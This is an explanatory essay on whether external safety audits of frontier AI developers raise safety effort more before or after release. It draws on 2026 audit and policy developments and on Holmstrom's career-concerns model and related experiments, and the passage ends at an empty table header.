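# Auditing AI developers before or after release: which timing raises safety effort

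## Safety audits of AI developers and where they fall in a model's life

In a safety audit, people outside an AI developer examine how safe its models are and how well it manages their risks. They can do this before the developer releases a model to the public, after the release, or both. If the auditors publish their findings, they also change what customers, investors, regulators and staff think of the developer. This gives the developer what economists call career concerns, an incentive to work harder today to improve what others later believe about its ability. An audit's timing affects how strong that incentive is and which work it rewards.

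*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets a demanding standard for audits. Auditors must check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and judge its systems and practices against outside standards, using deep access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Testing a chatbot through its public website is a useful form of assessment, but it doesn't meet this definition of an audit.

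The auditors might be nonprofit or commercial testing groups, law firms, accountants, security companies or government bodies. Few organisations know enough about all of biology, hacking, machine learning and corporate governance, so Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor who hires specialists and is responsible for the whole result. At a minimum, the auditors need to query the model freely. To draw stronger conclusions, they need a version with its safety filters switched off, to see what happens if the filters fail. They also need internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

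Developers test their own models too, and their testers usually see more than any outsider, but the same company wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An internal audit department doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because it still belongs to the company. Outside assessors can reduce the conflict and bring other expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), though it remains notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what it is meant to measure.

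How much an audit can establish depends on how much access the auditors have. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through a query interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
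| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; internal safety documents; staff across several teams | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of every model; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
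| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible. They say the nonprofit evaluation group METR conducted one of the first audits to reach AAL-1 when it reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic.

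The audit lengths in the table limit when each audit can happen. A three-week audit fits between the end of training and launch. One that lasts many months fits there only if the developer delays the launch or lets the auditors in while its engineers are still building the model, and one that lasts years must run through several releases. In practice, then, auditing only before release means auditing fairly shallowly.

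### One timeline

Safety effort means costly safety work that outsiders cannot observe directly. A developer does some of it before release and some after, and audits fall in between:

1. **Development effort.** The developer does safety work on a model before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or looking for weaknesses.
2. **Pre-deployment audit.** Outsiders finish an examination of the model before the public can use it.
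3. **Release.**
4. **Operating effort.** The developer monitors how people use the model, investigates problems and patches them.
5. **Post-deployment audit or incident report.** Outsiders examine the released model or the developer's conduct, or someone reports that the model caused harm or nearly did.
6. **Next model.** The developer starts on a successor, and the sequence begins again.

A developer has already put in nearly all of its development effort on a model by the time auditors finish a pre-deployment audit. The audit can influence that effort only because the developer knows that auditors are coming. Brundage and colleagues suggest that anticipating an independent review may encourage a company to invest in stronger protections earlier. Operating effort, by contrast, starts after the pre-deployment audit is over, when the audience may already have read the findings.

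A post-deployment audit assesses the operating effort for one model, and often the development effort too, since a flaw from training may surface only in use. It also comes before any serious work on the next model. Every audit therefore follows some effort and precedes other effort, so asking whether an early audit helps makes sense only for a specific effort.

In practice, a developer runs many models at once, including some that only its own staff use, and engineers keep changing released systems by swapping filters, adding tools or altering instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit out of date within days or weeks. They want a deep look at governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review whenever a release or a serious incident occurs, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. An annual audit of a whole company has no fixed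 place in any one model's life, and might come a week before one launch and five months after another.

They found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessments were still one-off snapshots. Developers usually granted access under private contracts and could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. So where no rule sets the timing, the developer has a large say in it.

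### The rules in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team and then an independent external auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

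Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord covers both development effort and operating effort, but it does not tie the audit to a release. The auditors' reports go to the board, and they can change what customers or investors believe, and so affect a company's reputation, only if the company publishes them.

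Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the state disclosure and whistleblower duties as starting then.

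The Illinois audit is fairly modest, since auditors verify only that a developer follows its own published safety framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that they do not test what a model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. A developer that promises little can pass easily. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools is a precedent for this worry, since its scope appears to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave, according to Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The Illinois law does require audit results to be published, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a redacted report that goes on the developer's website and to the state's attorney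 general.

The Illinois audit works mainly as a post-deployment audit because it is annual and concerns conduct, though it will also precede work on later models. At release, the state requires disclosure instead of an audit. The developer must publish a report before or at deployment that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outside evaluators took part. This duty does not itself require outside evaluators, so the report may say that none took part. During the operating period, the developer must also send risk summaries to a state agency, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

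California and New York already had laws on developers' safety frameworks, but in June 2026 the law firm Akerman saw no clear mechanism in either state for verifying that developers comply. California has since begun to build one. According to Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, one new California law convenes working groups to write standards for auditors, and another creates a state registry of auditors and bars anyone unregistered from auditing AI. Virginia's legislators have ordered a study of licensing. None of these measures yet sets when in a model's life an audit would take place.

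The European Union's AI Act directs official scrutiny mostly at models already on the market. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, itself or through independent experts, and Article 93 lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since August 2026. It has no general duty to approve them before launch.

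Government testers examine some models just before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. These tests are the closest current practice to a pre-deployment audit. The audience may learn little from them, though, because developers' published accounts of their models often leave out outside testers' methods and sometimes their names.

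### Incident reports and the registry flag

After a model's release, much of the information about its failures comes from people who encountered them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. China's rule concerns illegal content. The EU's rule will require companies to report serious incidents to national regulators once it is in operation. California's rule requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state and sets up a hotline for the public. Illinois has since added its own duty. *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* (Developments Today), published before the governor signed the bill, gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours, or 24 if someone may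 be in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose adverse-event reporting for AI, like the systems governments already use for medicines and medical devices. They argue mainly that no test before release will find every failure, because many failures depend on who uses a model and for what, and because other companies can weaken its protections when they adapt it. Regulators would have to specify which events count, what a report contains, who files it and how soon, who sees it, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring reports for a narrow class of severe events and keep other reporting voluntary, because broad or vague duties tend to produce either no reports or many useless ones.

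A reporting system can help an industry learn or hold companies to account, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people stop volunteering information that will be used against them. Their best example of learning is the US aviation system, which has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identities from the reports, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use them for enforcement. However, only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined the rail version, so copying the design does not guarantee success. As evidence that accountability can also work, Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents cut identity-theft complaints by about 10 percent on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

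The best-known public databases of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and curators filter them. An entry can name the company involved and stay online for years, so it comes fairly close to a permanent mark, but no auditor or regulator has to confirm the allegation first. Wei and Heim doubt that such databases do much for accountability beyond raising awareness.

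A registry flag would be a stronger measure, a lasting public mark against a named developer for a failure found after release. Wei and Heim describe no AI reporting scheme that issues one. California's new registry lists auditors, not developers. The nearest proposal is the "live AI assurance tracker" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a public website where an oversight body would show each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Since the body would keep those entries up to date, a better conclusion could presumably replace a bad one, whereas a flag would stay. The registry flag is therefore best treated as a thought experiment, though a legislature could enact one without much difficulty.

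### Two questions

When outsiders cannot see a developer's safety effort, does a public audit increase that effort most if it happens before release, after release, or both? The best timing may differ for safety effort during development and during operation, and an audit that increases one could reduce the other.

The second question is whether a lasting flag for failures after release would make developers avoid the risk of trying unproven safety methods, even where testing before release would encourage them to take it. A developer that tries such a method learns something about its own skill at making models safe, and so does its audience if the result becomes public.

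## How reputation gives an unobserved agent a reason to work

Customers and regulators cannot reward safety work that they cannot see, but a developer may still do it out of concern for its reputation. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and the standard model of it is in Bengt Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999).

The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers care so much about their reputation in the job market that employers often don't need contracts tying pay to results. In his paper, Holmstrom built a model to check this and found that Fama was right under some narrow assumptions but wrong in general.

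### The model

An agent works for several periods and in each one produces a result that everybody can see:

y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is the agent's ability, a is effort and ε is noise, or luck. The audience sees only their sum, y. If y were an AI developer's published audit score, a high score could come from lasting competence, extra work on this one model, or auditors who happened to ask easy questions.

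Employers pay the agent before the work starts, so pay can't depend on the result. They compete for the agent, which pushes pay up to what they expect the agent to produce. If there were only one period, the agent would do nothing. The agent would also do nothing over many periods if everyone knew θ, because nobody would learn anything from a good result. So Holmstrom assumes that nobody knows θ, not even the agent. Everyone starts with the same belief about it, a normal distribution with mean m_1 and precision h_1. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so high precision means little uncertainty.) The noise is also normal, with mean zero and precision h_ε.

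In this model, the agent tries to distort a measurement of its own ability, which the agent doesn't know either. Economists therefore call this "signal jamming". In most economic models of signalling, by contrast, people know how good they are and try to prove it.

Two periods are enough to see how it works. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, solves a two-period version. The derivation below follows it and adds a discount factor δ, which is how much the agent values a reward next period compared with the same reward now. In the second period the agent does no work, since there is no later employer to impress, and pay equals expected ability alone. In the first period:

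1. The audience works out how much effort to expect, a*, and subtracts it from the result. The remainder, y − a*, is its evidence about ability.
2. It averages this evidence with its earlier belief, weighting each by its precision. The new estimate of ability is (h_1·m_1 + h_ε·(y − a*)) / (h_1 + h_ε).
3. One more unit of effort raises y by one unit, so it raises the estimate by h_ε/(h_1 + h_ε). This fraction is the reputational incentive.
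4. The agent collects the reward one period later, and keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in.

The agent therefore chooses the effort at which

marginal cost of effort = δ · h_ε/(h_1 + h_ε)

For example, suppose h_1 = h_ε = 1, δ = 1, and effort a costs a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. The agent then chooses a = 1/2. If an extra unit of effort is worth one unit to the employer, the efficient effort is 1, so reputation induces half that much effort.

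In the formula, effort drops to 1/5 if the audience starts out four times as sure about ability (h_1 = 4), because one more result hardly changes its mind. Effort rises to 4/5 if the result is four times as precise (h_ε = 4). An agent who values the future half as much works half as hard. A separate public finding about ability would also change how sure the audience is, so its effect on effort depends on whether it arrives before or after the work.

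### Why the agent works although nobody is fooled

The audience knows the agent's costs and can solve the same equation, so it expects effort of 1/2 and subtracts that from the result it observes. On average, its estimate of the agent's ability doesn't change, so the agent bears an effort cost of 1/8 and gains no reputation. The agent still has a reason to work, because the audience can't see its effort. If it stopped, the audience would still subtract 1/2 and would, on average, underestimate its ability.

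The trouble is that the audience will subtract 1/2 anyway. Suppose that it starts by rating the agent's ability at 10, and that ability and luck together come to 11. With the numbers from the basic example, the agent could have chosen any of these:

| Effort | Result | Result minus the expected 0.5 | New estimate of ability | Cost of effort | Estimate minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 0 | 10.25 |
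| 0.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.50 | 0.125 | 10.375 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 10.75 | 0.5 | 10.25 |

An agent who slacks off saves 0.125 in effort but loses 0.25 in reputation, because the audience mistakes the missing effort for a lack of ability. An agent who works twice as hard as expected seems more able than they are, but the benefit is too small to justify the extra effort. Holmstrom compares the situation to a rat race.

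The agent would prefer that the audience expect no effort and get none, which would leave 10.5 in the last column. This would not last, because effort of 0.5 would then raise the audience's estimate to 10.75 at a cost of 0.125. The agent would start working, and the audience would learn to expect it. The agent wants to do exactly what the audience expects only when the audience expects effort of 0.5.

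All of this requires the audience to subtract the right amount of effort when it estimates ability from results. If it expects effort of 0.5 from an agent who puts in 0.7, it will overestimate the agent's ability by 0.1 on average. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies an audience that is certain of the wrong average ability, while the agent knows the right one. This audience keeps seeing results that its beliefs about ability cannot explain, and may draw the wrong conclusions about something else. Holmstrom's claim that the manager "cannot fool the market" holds when the market's beliefs are right to begin with.

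It also matters that the result depends on the sum of ability and effort, so that, as *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) points out, it is equally informative about ability however hard the agent works. If effort changed how much a result revealed, the incentive would depend on how much effort the audience expected. There could then be several equilibria, perhaps one with hard work and one without, each matching what everyone expects.

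Reputation can also produce the wrong amount of work. Holmstrom shows that when output is effort multiplied by ability, agents whom the audience rates highly work too much and agents whom it rates poorly work too little. He also mentions a pure signalling model of schooling, in which students work hard for grades and the work helps their reputation but is worth nothing to anyone else. In general, the return to impressing people matches the value of the work only under special conditions.

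### Why effort fades

The audience learns about ability from each result, so later results count for less. With h_1 = h_ε = 1, the first result gets a weight of 1/2 in the audience's new estimate, the second gets 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. If ability never changes, the audience eventually knows it almost exactly, and the agent can barely change the estimate by working harder. Holmstrom shows that effort then falls towards zero.

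A long career also strengthens the incentive to work early, because a good first result raises every later estimate. The first result's effect shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the example, an extra unit of effort in the first period raises the audience's estimate by 1/2 after one result, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The agent adds up all these gains, discounting the later ones.

Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, points out that Holmstrom's published formula for this sum wrongly counts the current period's pay among the rewards for current effort, although the employer has already paid it. The sum should start one period later. For an endless career with δ = 0.9, the corrected formula gives effort in the basic example of about 1.56 in the first period, 1.23 in the second, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.15 in the fiftieth. (These are illustrative calculations,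 not results from either paper.) The uncorrected formula would give 2.56 in the first period.

Since efficient effort is 1 in this example, the agent works too hard at first and too little later. The Nobel committee's *Popular information* on Holmstrom's prize describes this as a drawback of career concerns. Holmstrom cited a study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham in which younger workers tended to be more productive than older ones in the same kind of job, though he admitted that the evidence was not overwhelmingly strong. Younger workers might be more productive for many other reasons.

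Effort doesn't have to fade if ability keeps changing. Holmstrom supposes that each period adds a random shock to θ, up or down. Old results then go out of date, and the audience never finishes learning. Eventually it forgets as fast as it learns, and its uncertainty settles at a constant level. Effort settles too, at the point where

marginal cost of effort = δ(1 − μ)/(1 − δμ)

and μ is the weight that the audience gives its old estimate when a new result comes in. If ability barely changes, μ is close to 1 and effort is close to zero. If it changes a lot, μ is small and the agent has to keep proving itself.

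He proves in Proposition 1 that this settled level of effort is never above the efficient level. It comes closer to the efficient level the more patient the agent is, the more ability varies from period to period, and the less noise there is in the results. Fama was right in the special case where the agent doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 1), because effort is then exactly efficient as long as there are some shocks to ability, however small.

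If the agent discounts the future at all, effort depends heavily on the size of the shocks to ability. In an illustrative calculation with δ = 0.9 and the same costs as before, effort settles at about 0.85 if the shocks have the same variance as the noise in the results, and at about 0.46 if they have a hundredth of that variance. The corresponding comparison for a developer is between how fast its competence at making models safe changes from one model to the next and how noisy the public evidence is.

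A second proposition describes how effort reaches its long-run level. If the audience starts out more uncertain about the agent than it will be in the long run, as it usually does with a newcomer, the agent has a strong incentive at first, and effort falls steadily to that level. If the audience starts out less uncertain than it will be in the long run, effort rises instead.

Heinsalu found another slip in the formula for changing ability, where a product has one term too many. The formula for the settled level was correct, although it does not follow from the equation that Holmstrom printed before it. Heinsalu also adds conditions on how much the agent dislikes effort. For example, effort can fall to zero only if the agent dislikes even the smallest amount of it, because an agent who does not mind some amount of work will keep doing that amount.

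The case without discounting (δ = 1) is a bigger problem. If ability is fixed, the sum of future gains is infinite at every stage of a career, so effort does not fade. If ability changes, the agent's total payoff is infinite and has no well-defined maximum. The condition for efficient effort still has a solution, but it is the agent's choice only by assumption. The exactly efficient case was already unrealistic, and this makes it look rather fragile too. Heinsalu concludes that with discounting, the results remain qualitatively the same.

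### Do people behave this way?

The model is hard to test on real careers, because researchers rarely know what employers knew when they set someone's pay. In a laboratory, researchers can control what employers know. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, ran a simplified version with 84 students in Bonn and London. The students played 12 rounds in groups of seven, with three "managers" and four "firms" in each group. Each round, a computer gave each manager a secret ability between 0 and 19, with every number equally likely. Managers didn't know their own ability. They chose an effort between 0 and 19 and paid more for higher numbers. The firms then bid for them, and a firm that hired a manager earned that manager's ability minus the wage, so effort was worth nothing to the firms.

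Firms saw only the sum of ability and effort in half of the groups, and saw ability separately in the other half. Firms that can see ability have no reason to pay for effort, so selfish and rational managers in those groups should choose zero effort.

The prediction for the first kind of group is less precise, because Koch and colleagues show that any effort from 0 to 12 can be an equilibrium. The experiment involves no luck, so firms should give the result full weight, and managers should work until one more unit of effort costs 1, which happens at 12. But if firms expect an effort of only 2, no total above 21 should occur, and they can believe almost anything when one does. They might rate a manager who scores 22 at only 7, which would make extra effort risky. Holmstrom's normal distributions avoid this problem because every result is possible. To get a single prediction of 12 here, one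 has to assume that a higher total never lowers the firms' estimate. The experiment therefore tests whether hiding ability raises effort, but can't show much about whether it raises effort by the right amount.

Hiding managers' ability raised their effort. Effort averaged 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Managers chose zero effort 17 percent of the time when ability was hidden, compared with 40 percent when it was visible.

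The firms' bids also fit the theory. When firms saw only the total, their bids rose by 0.38 for each extra point of ability and by 0.43 for each extra point of effort, so they rewarded the two about equally. When they saw ability, the figures were 0.58 and 0.02. The firms had to learn to discount the totals properly. In the first six rounds, 77 percent of the wages managers accepted lost the firm money, compared with 36 percent in the last six. After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked firms in the groups where ability was hidden what ability they would infer from each possible total. The firms' average answers matched the managers' true ability fairly well.

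Average effort should have been zero when firms could see a manager's ability, but it was 4.17. Koch and colleagues suggest that managers hardly noticed they were working for nothing, since they still earned 8.31 in an average round, whereas firms that bid more than a manager's visible ability lost 16.39. Effort also can't go below zero, so every mistake raises the average. Effort in these groups fell over time, to around 3. This explanation seems reasonable, but it means that much of the effort in the experiment had nothing to do with reputation. The incentive Holmstrom described accounts for the difference of about 2.8 between the groups with hidden and visible ability.

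### An experiment with the opposite result

Three years earlier, *Career concerns in a simple experimental labour market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2006) had reported the opposite result from an experiment with the same abilities and effort costs. The working-paper version (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003) describes 112 students in Erfurt, again in groups of three managers and four firms, with usable data from six groups with hidden ability and seven with visible ability. Managers kept the same ability for two periods, then drew a new one. In each period, firms made wage offers, managers chose their effort after accepting a wage, and the employer received ability plus effort. In theory, first-period effort should have been 12 when ability was hidden and zero when it was visible. It averaged 3.54 and 5.60, respectively. (The published version has 3.56 and 5.50, according to Koch and colleagues.)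 The difference was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, but the result does not support the prediction.

Koch and colleagues attribute this to gift exchange, a common finding in experiments where an employer pays first and the worker then chooses how hard to work. Many people return a generous wage with extra effort, even when nobody can make them. With two periods, workers also have a reason to build a reputation for doing so, which is easier when firms can tell effort from ability. Koch and colleagues had removed both motives from their own experiment by having firms pay only after the effort and gain nothing from it.

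Some of the data fit this explanation well. In the Erfurt groups with visible ability, firms raised their second-period offers by 0.32 for each point of first-period effort, while firms in the later experiment paid essentially nothing for it. Managers in Erfurt also kept working in the second period, when they had no reputation left to protect. Their effort averaged 2.52 with hidden ability and 3.14 with visible ability.

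But gift exchange explains only the smaller part of the disagreement. Managers in Erfurt worked about 1.3 points harder than those in Bonn and London when ability was visible, but 3.4 points less when it was hidden. An extra motive to be generous should not cut effort in half. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that players may have settled on a low-effort equilibrium because goodwill was hard to display. That is possible, but any effort level from 0 to 12 counts as an equilibrium, so the same explanation would fit almost any result.

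Irlenbusch and Sliwka themselves doubted part of the explanation. If managers returned favours more readily when firms could see their effort, wages should have affected effort more strongly in those groups, but they didn't. An extra unit of first-period wage went with 0.22 more effort when ability was hidden and 0.17 more when it was visible. The effort that did not depend on the wage was 0.7 when ability was hidden and 2.7 when it was visible. Irlenbusch and Sliwka think people may find it more natural to show they are willing to work than to pretend to be talented.

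The two experiments differ in the order of wages and effort, in whether effort benefits the firm, in the number of periods and in where the students came from. Comparing about a dozen groups from each can't show which of these differences reversed the result. That would take an experiment that changed them one at a time. The later experiment is still the better test of Holmstrom's mechanism because it leaves managers with hardly any other reason to work, and they worked harder when firms couldn't see their ability. The Erfurt result suggests that when the audience gains from the effort, as a developer's customers do from safety work, people may work harder if others can see their effort, which is the opposite of what Holmstrom's model implies.

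## What a public audit does to effort when it comes before or after the work

In Holmstrom's model, the audience learns about an agent's ability only from the agent's results. A public audit gives the audience another source of information. This can raise or lower a developer's effort, depending on what the auditors measure. Timing matters mainly because auditors can't measure work the developer hasn't done yet.

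No published study applies the model to AI audits, so the effort figures for developers are illustrative calculations. They use the basic example's assumptions: effort a costs a²/2, the developer doesn't discount the future, and every precision is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Auditing ability

Suppose the auditors measure only a developer's lasting ability to make models safe. They might interview its safety staff and study how it handled older models, then publish a score

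z = θ + η

where θ is ability and η is noise with precision h_t. Work on the current model doesn't affect this score. The audience also sees the current model's result, y = θ + a + ε, where a is effort and ε is luck.

The audience now averages its earlier belief, the audit score and the result (after subtracting the effort it expected), weighting each by its precision. Extra effort raises only the result, so the reputational incentive is

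h_ε/(h_1 + h_t + h_ε)

The audit adds a term only to the denominator, so effort falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Liang gives this case, with the same numbers, as a student exercise. An audit four times as precise would cut effort to 1/6. A perfect audit would cut it to zero, because the audience would already know the developer's ability and learn nothing more about it from results.

A public audit has the same effect on effort whether it comes before or after the work. If it comes before, the audience starts with a precision of h_1 + h_t instead of h_1, and the basic formula gives the fraction. If it comes after, the developer knows while working that the audience will also have the audit to judge by, and the fraction is the same.

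In this model, a developer works equally hard after an ability audit whether it did well or badly. A better result raises the audience's estimate of the developer's ability but doesn't change how certain the audience is of that estimate, and only the audience's uncertainty affects effort. This is hard to believe of real companies, and it stops being true if effort and ability multiply instead of adding.

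### Auditing the work

Now suppose the auditors test the current model instead. A safe model may come from a competent developer or a hard-working one, so their score is

s = θ + a + η

with precision h_s. Extra effort raises both this score and the later result, and the reputational incentive becomes

(h_ε + h_s)/(h_1 + h_ε + h_s)

Effort rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

The public learns the same amount about ability from either audit, since the final precision of its estimate is 3 in both cases, but the developer works twice as hard under one as under the other. A regulator therefore can't predict an audit's effect on effort from how informative the audit is.

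An audit can only detect effort made before it. A test of the model affects later effort in the same way as an ability audit. The audience subtracts the effort it expected from the score and treats the rest as evidence about the developer's ability. Once it knows more about that ability, it gives less weight to what happens next. Testing a model before release therefore encourages development effort and discourages operating effort. It discourages operating effort less if the developer's ability changes quickly, because old findings go out of date.

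Real auditors will also miss some of the work. If an extra unit of effort raises the audit score by only κ, the numerator becomes h_ε + κ·h_s, and the new incentive is a weighted average of κ and the old incentive, the one developers had before the audit. So the audit raises effort only if κ is greater than the old incentive, which was 1/2 in the example. If auditors pick up 0.4 of each extra unit, effort falls to 0.47, and making the audit four times as precise lowers it further, to 0.43. Audits that miss some of the work therefore help most where reputation alone gave developers little reason to work.

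### Why better information can reduce effort

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, derived a general rule that covers both kinds of audit and doesn't need normal distributions. The agent chooses the effort at which

marginal cost of effort = cov(θ, f_a/f)

Here f is the probability density of what the audience sees, and f_a is how much a little more effort would change it. The likelihood ratio, f_a/f, is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely and negative for outcomes that it makes less likely. The covariance is large, and reputation therefore motivates effort, when the outcomes that effort makes more likely are also the ones that able agents tend to produce. With Holmstrom's normal distributions, the covariance is h_ε/(h_1 + h_ε), which is the basic formula.

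Dewatripont and colleagues show how an extra finding changes an agent's incentives when the audience already sees a result. The effect depends on two questions, both asked with that result held fixed. The first is whether a higher score on the extra finding would make the audience think better of the agent's ability. The second is whether more effort would make a higher score more likely. Under some regularity conditions, the finding strengthens incentives if the answers are both yes or both no, and weakens them if the answers differ.

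A higher score on an ability audit is good news about a developer's ability. Effort doesn't affect the score, but it does change what score to expect once the result is fixed. If a developer got a result of 11 by working harder than anyone expected, less of the 11 came from ability, so an ability audit will probably produce a lower score. The audit could therefore expose developers that made up for weak ability with hard work, which is unfortunate because the public wants them to do that.

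Information about luck has the opposite effect. If auditors publish an estimate of how easy their test was, then for a given result, an easier test is bad news about the developer's ability, and more effort means that less of the result came from an easy test. Both relationships are negative, so the incentive for effort rises. In another exercise by Liang, the solution is an effort of 2/3, the same as from a second test of the model. Auditors could publish the estimate before the work starts without weakening the incentive, as long as they didn't give away the questions.

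Some information makes no difference. Dewatripont and colleagues prove two results of this kind:

- If effort has no further influence on a finding once the audience knows the original result, publishing the finding changes nothing. A blurred copy of the original result is an example.
- If a finding adds nothing to the audience's estimate of ability once it knows the original result, publishing it changes nothing either, even if the agent can influence it.

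Suppose an auditor publishes a rough count of the hours that staff spent on safety, and these hours are unrelated to ability. An employer could use this count to pay by the hour. But the last result implies that the developer gains no reputation from working longer hours. Holmstrom's audience already believes that it knows how hard the developer works, so it attributes a surprisingly high count to a counting error and doesn't change its mind about the developer's effort or ability.

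An audit that only checks whether a developer did the work it promised comes fairly close to this, so the model gives little reason to expect reputation to make such an audit effective. Fines for failing the audit could still work. This conclusion depends on the audience being sure about effort. A less certain audience would use the count to work out how much of a good outcome came from effort, which would reduce the reward for working.

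Some findings get worse when people work harder. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, an agent's work wears out a machine, and the audience takes a machine in good condition as a sign of talent, so publishing the machine's condition makes the agent work less. Incident counts could have the same effect on AI developers. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more failures, and if the audience treats every reported failure as evidence of incompetence, the developer can most easily protect its reputation by no longer looking for them. In the formula, this makes κ negative. At κ = −1, the incentive in the example is zero.

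Dewatripont and colleagues show that if ability is normally distributed and every finding measures ability plus effort, the incentive equals the share of the audience's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, that the findings remove. This holds for one assessor or a panel, and for any pattern of noise in their scores. Adding auditors who all make the same mistakes therefore does little to raise the incentive, because the fifth opinion removes hardly any of the uncertainty that the first four left.

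Telling the public which risks a developer works on might also help, because "safety" is a fairly vague mission. In the companion paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1998), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole found that government agencies have weaker incentives when they pursue several missions, and that the problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions those are.

### Effort before and after release

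A developer works on the same model both before release and after it, so a single effort level leaves out the choice that audit timing affects most. Consider one model with two stages:

1. The developer chooses its development effort.
2. Auditors test the model before release. Their score is ability plus development effort plus noise.
3. The developer releases the model and chooses its operating effort.
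4. The public sees a record of how the model behaved. This is ability plus development effort plus operating effort plus separate noise.
5. The developer receives a reward equal to the audience's estimate of its ability.

With the early audit alone, the developer chooses a development effort of 1/2 and an operating effort of zero, because operating effort can't improve anything that anyone will see. With the record alone, it chooses 1/2 at each stage. With both, the audience gives the audit score and the record a weight of 1/3 each. Development effort raises both, while operating effort raises only the record, so the developer chooses a development effort of 2/3 and an operating effort of 1/3.

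Adding an early audit to the record therefore moves effort forward and leaves the total at 1. It also makes the work slightly more expensive, since the cost of effort rises with its square and the developer now divides its effort unevenly. The total cost goes from 0.25 to 0.28. As far as effort is concerned, the early audit is worth having only if a unit of development effort is worth at least 1/6 more than a unit of operating effort, on the same scale as the costs. (An early audit can also stop a dangerous model from coming out, which may matter more than any of this.)

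A regulator could instead send the same auditors in at the end, when their score would reflect both development and operating effort. In the basic example, the developer then chooses an effort level of 2/3 at each stage, which is the same development effort as with the early audit and twice the operating effort.

The comparison changes with the assumptions. In this table, the first number in each pair is development effort and the second is operating effort.

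| Assumptions | Record only | Early audit and record | Late audit and record |
|---|---|---|---|
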